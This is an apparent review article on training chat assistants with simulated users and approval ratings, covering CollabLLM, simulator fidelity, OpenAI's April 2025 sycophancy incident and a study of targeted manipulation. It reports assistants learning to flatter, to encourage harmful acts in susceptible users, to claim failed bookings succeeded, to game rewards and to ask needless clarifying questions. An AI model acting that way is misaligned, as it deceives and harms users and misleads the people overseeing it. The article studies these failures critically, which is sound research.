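The team trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and compared it with the original model without this training and with a version that was only told to ask questions. The table shows results for the variant that kept learning from new simulated conversations.

| Task and measure | Untrained | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: overlap with the target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
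| Code: share passing the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: share correct | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity, out of 100 (documents / code / mathematics) | 46 / 22 / 44 | 62 / 33.7 / 46 | 92 / 52 / 60 |
| Tokens per conversation, thousands (same order) | 2.49 / 1.59 / 3.40 | 2.18 / 1.51 / 2.90 | 2.00 / 1.31 / 2.37 |

Wu and colleagues summarise the gains over the better comparison as 18.5% in task performance and 46.3% in interactivity. The gains in task performance are small in absolute terms. On 200 mathematics problems, the improvement from 12.5% to 16.5% is eight more correct answers, which chance could easily produce. The gain in interactivity is much larger, but training had rewarded the assistant for scoring well on a similar rating by a language model.

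The assistant also learned to ask for clarification when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions, it answered 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90% before training. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%.

The study with people is better evidence. Wu and colleagues recruited 201 online workers to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the untrained assistant. They spent 15.6% less time than with the assistant told to ask questions, which often asked unnecessary ones. One worker complained that the untrained assistant "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". CollabLLM's users liked its questions, though one had to repeat information already given.

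The workers judged their own documents, so the study shows that they were more satisfied but doesn't show that other readers would find the documents better. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit depended on a realistic simulated user.

### How closely simulated users match people

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a small assistant in the same way but with different simulated users. One simulated user was a language model told to play a user, as in CollabLLM. Another had been trained to imitate the users in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Then 283 people wrote with two assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn.

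| Test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-playing user | Trained with the imitated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the role-playing user (out of 100) | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Score with the imitated users (out of 100) | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Share of people's choices won against the untrained assistant | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score by 20 points when the same program tested it, but made no detectable difference when people tested it. The program's test also failed to distinguish the two trained assistants, although people preferred the one trained with imitated users 57.3% of the time. Suh and colleagues attribute this to role-playing models being too predictable and cooperative. Real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated, and an assistant trained with a role-playing model isn't trained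 to handle this behaviour.

Using a larger role-playing model did not significantly improve the assistant, whereas using a larger imitation model produced a better one. Giving the role-playing model real opening messages and a variety of personalities helped somewhat in automated tests. These results show that a high score with a role-playing user can't replace a study with people. They don't overturn CollabLLM's study with people, because Suh and colleagues used a different assistant and a simpler reward for the whole conversation.

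The gap also appears in customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 airline and shopping requests to the same assistant. The assistant succeeded on 63.6% of the requests from people and up to 77.8% of those from simulated users. Of the messages from GPT-4o, one of the simulated users, 49% were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of the messages from people. Simulated users also tended to give all the details at once and to complain less than people did when the assistant made a mistake.

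Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, success rates and ratings into an index of how closely a simulated user matched people. The best simulated user scored 76 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Four models built to imitate people scored 47 to 67. One of them, UserLM-8B, had learned from WildChat users, as had the simulator that worked best for Suh and colleagues.

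These results seem to conflict because the tasks differ. In open conversation, the simulator can write anything a user might plausibly write. A simulated customer also has to keep to a particular order, name and set of wishes. Zhou and colleagues think the specialised models followed instructions too poorly to do this. For example, UserLM-8B sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

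*LOGIGEN* (2026) uses the term "user-simulator hacking" for when an assistant adapts too closely to one simulated user. An assistant trained with a less varied simulator earned higher rewards sooner, but its performance was less robust. The latest attempt at a remedy, *MIMESIS* (2026), trains a simulator on human conversations and on 13 patterns of realistic behaviour. Assistants trained with it did better with nine unfamiliar simulated users than assistants trained with GPT-5.5. This is encouraging, but Suh and colleagues' results show why tests with people are still necessary.

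### When approval becomes the reward

Developers can avoid the simulation gap by learning from their actual users, but most of the feedback they get is approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a chat assistant to get more "Love" reactions, then compared versions on randomly assigned real users. A version that gave these reactions moderate weight received 9.7% more of them than the original, and one that gave them more weight received 28% more. The second version also showed visible reward hacking, raising its score in ways the designers had not intended. Reactions rose most in emotional uses such as companionship and relationship support, where approval may be least reliable as a sign of good advice.

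OpenAI had the same problem on a much larger scale. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the assistant sycophantic (excessively flattering and agreeable). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the assistant also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company saw that something was wrong. It changed the assistant's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

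OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had judged this and other changes beneficial individually, but it believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Invented numbers show how a small change in the weights can have a large effect. Suppose the main reward gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have weight w and the main reward has the rest, the totals are

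frank reply = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering reply = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

They are equal at w = 1/3. Training favours frankness when w is lower and flattery when it is higher. Two changes that each raise the weight of approval by 0.2 would be harmless alone, but together they would make training favour flattery.

The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it could not reveal that the model had become too eager for approval. OpenAI released the update based on these results and later called that the wrong decision.

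OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B results look good, and give more weight to testers' impressions and to long-term satisfaction. This account is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it does not separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes. OpenAI also reported that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that this happened generally.

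### Finding the users who reward bad advice

Six months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of training in a controlled experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs ratings from simulated users. In each round, the assistant held conversations, language models playing the users rated them, and an algorithm shifted the assistant toward replies like the approved ones and away from replies like the disapproved ones.

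The researchers set up four situations in which a user might reward a bad reply:

- A user in a therapy-like conversation wants support for a harmful habit. The assistant learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use.
- A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead.
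- A user asks a political question that reveals an opinion. The assistant learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. At first every simulated user could be won over in this way, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the team repeated that test with only 2% of users susceptible. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the assistant. The assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and gave the other users appropriate advice. It could still learn to do this when the descriptions did not say outright that a user was gullible.

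The ratings of the other 98% would keep the assistant honest with susceptible users only if it had to treat everyone alike. Suppose susceptible users give +1 for encouragement and −1 for honest advice, and everyone else does the reverse. Honest advice for all earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and encouragement for all earns −0.96. An assistant that can tell the groups apart earns 1 by giving each what it rewards. That is only 0.04 more than honest advice for all, so a developer watching overall satisfaction would barely notice that susceptible users now get encouragement instead of honest advice.

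To reduce the harmful behaviour, Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. This improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. They also had GPT-4o-mini reject harmful conversations before the assistant could learn from them. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter worked well in every setting. In the therapy and political conversations, the assistant could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline cases that passed the filter. In the booking task, it stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded and instead tried to talk users out of the trip, which was harder to detect.

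Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning before replying, it usually justified the harmful advice as being good for the user, so reading that reasoning would not have been a dependable safeguard.

No real people took part, and the researchers chose which simulated users would approve of bad advice. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if some users approve of bad advice, but not how many real users would. The researchers cite a separate study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on ratings from real people taught models to mislead their evaluators about facts and code. The researchers also found harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, but all these models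 are now old, and no one seems to have directly repeated the experiment on newer ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that training on human feedback may reward manipulation, and that evidence on how large the effects will be is limited.

### Changing the person who gives the reward

A chat assistant's replies can change the user who rates it, so the assistant can raise its reward either by giving better help or by making the user easier to please. A robot arm can't change how its success classifier scores it in this way.

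Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, give a formal treatment of the step in which a system influences a person. They call people impressionable if the probabilities of their possible responses depend on how the system presents its advice. A program might make a prediction about a patient's scan and then decide whether to consult a physician. If it does, it chooses a signal s to show, such as its prediction with a confidence score or a warning. The loss, which the system tries to keep low, is

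loss = (1 − r) × error of the program's answer + r × (error of the combined answer + cost of asking)

where r is 1 if the program consults the physician and 0 if it does not. The combined answer depends on the physician's response, whose probabilities depend on s. The system therefore has to choose what to show as well as when to ask. Gao and colleagues use records of past consultations to predict the outcome of each choice. Their guarantees require records that cover the different ways of presenting advice.

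Influence is useful in this model because the system measures error against the true diagnosis. Measuring approval instead changes which signal is best. In an invented example, a program classifies 100 scans as healthy or diseased and gets 80 right. With a confident display, the physician accepts every answer, so 20 diagnoses are wrong. With a cautious display, the physician accepts 78 of the 80 correct answers and overrules 12 of the 20 wrong ones, which leaves 10 errors. A system rewarded for accuracy would choose the cautious display, but one rewarded for agreement would choose the confident display, because the physician then agrees 100 times instead of 86.

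Gao and colleagues treat each case separately, but a user returns to a chat assistant with beliefs that earlier replies may have changed. A learner that looks further ahead can then gain more reward by influencing the user. Suppose frank and flattering replies both earn a reward of 0.6 today, but flattery makes the user more trusting, so every later reply earns 0.8. A learner that considers only today's reward has no reason to flatter. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted reward is 0.6/0.1 = 6 for frankness and 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8/0.1 = 7.8 for flattery.

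Rewarding long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI planned, would therefore discourage replies that please people now and disappoint them later, but not replies that make them steadily more dependent and more satisfied. CollabLLM's longer-term reward is safer where its task score comes from an outside standard, such as whether code runs. Williams and colleagues expected longer horizons to make manipulation more effective, but their training became unstable when they tried horizons of up to ten steps.

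Some evidence suggests that agreeable assistants change people. According to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found that an assistant that fully affirmed its users made them less willing to repair relationships and more trusting of the assistant. This is worrying because users may be worse off even as the ratings improve. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) cites another study in which three weeks with a sycophantic assistant affected where people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their social lives.

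Warning users about sycophancy may not fully protect them from false beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) mathematically models users who update their beliefs perfectly rationally. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic were much less likely to spiral into a false belief, but their risk was still higher than with a chatbot that merely made things up. The model shows that careful reasoning does not fully protect people, but it does not measure how often real users, who are not ideal reasoners, are harmed.

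### What users have agreed to

The workers who tested CollabLLM knew they were in a study. They agreed to share their text in a public dataset, and the researchers asked them to leave out personal details and checked that they had. The toothbrushing trial had more safeguards: approval from an ethics board, a registered plan and staff who checked for faults every day.

OpenAI tested the April update to ChatGPT on some users and then released it to everyone. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it doesn't mention asking for separate consent to either step. People may accept when they sign up that a company will test and improve its product, but that is much less specific than agreeing to a described experiment with a known length and risks. A user who presses thumbs-up on a comforting reply may not realise that the rating can change what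 the assistant tells other people.

Williams and colleagues chose not to run an experiment with real users, partly because repeatedly deploying such models to them and retraining on their feedback could be unethical. Companies already deploy and retrain models this way, though not with situations designed to reward harm. Their users therefore need some of the protections that trial participants get, especially having someone assigned to look for harm that ratings don't show.

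OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It also planned to let volunteers try some new versions before release. Volunteers would know they were testing something, which improves consent, but people who like giving feedback may differ from those who depend on the assistant for personal advice. A small test could also easily miss susceptible users if they are rare. If 2% of users are susceptible, for example, a group of 30 volunteers would have a 55% chance of including none of them.
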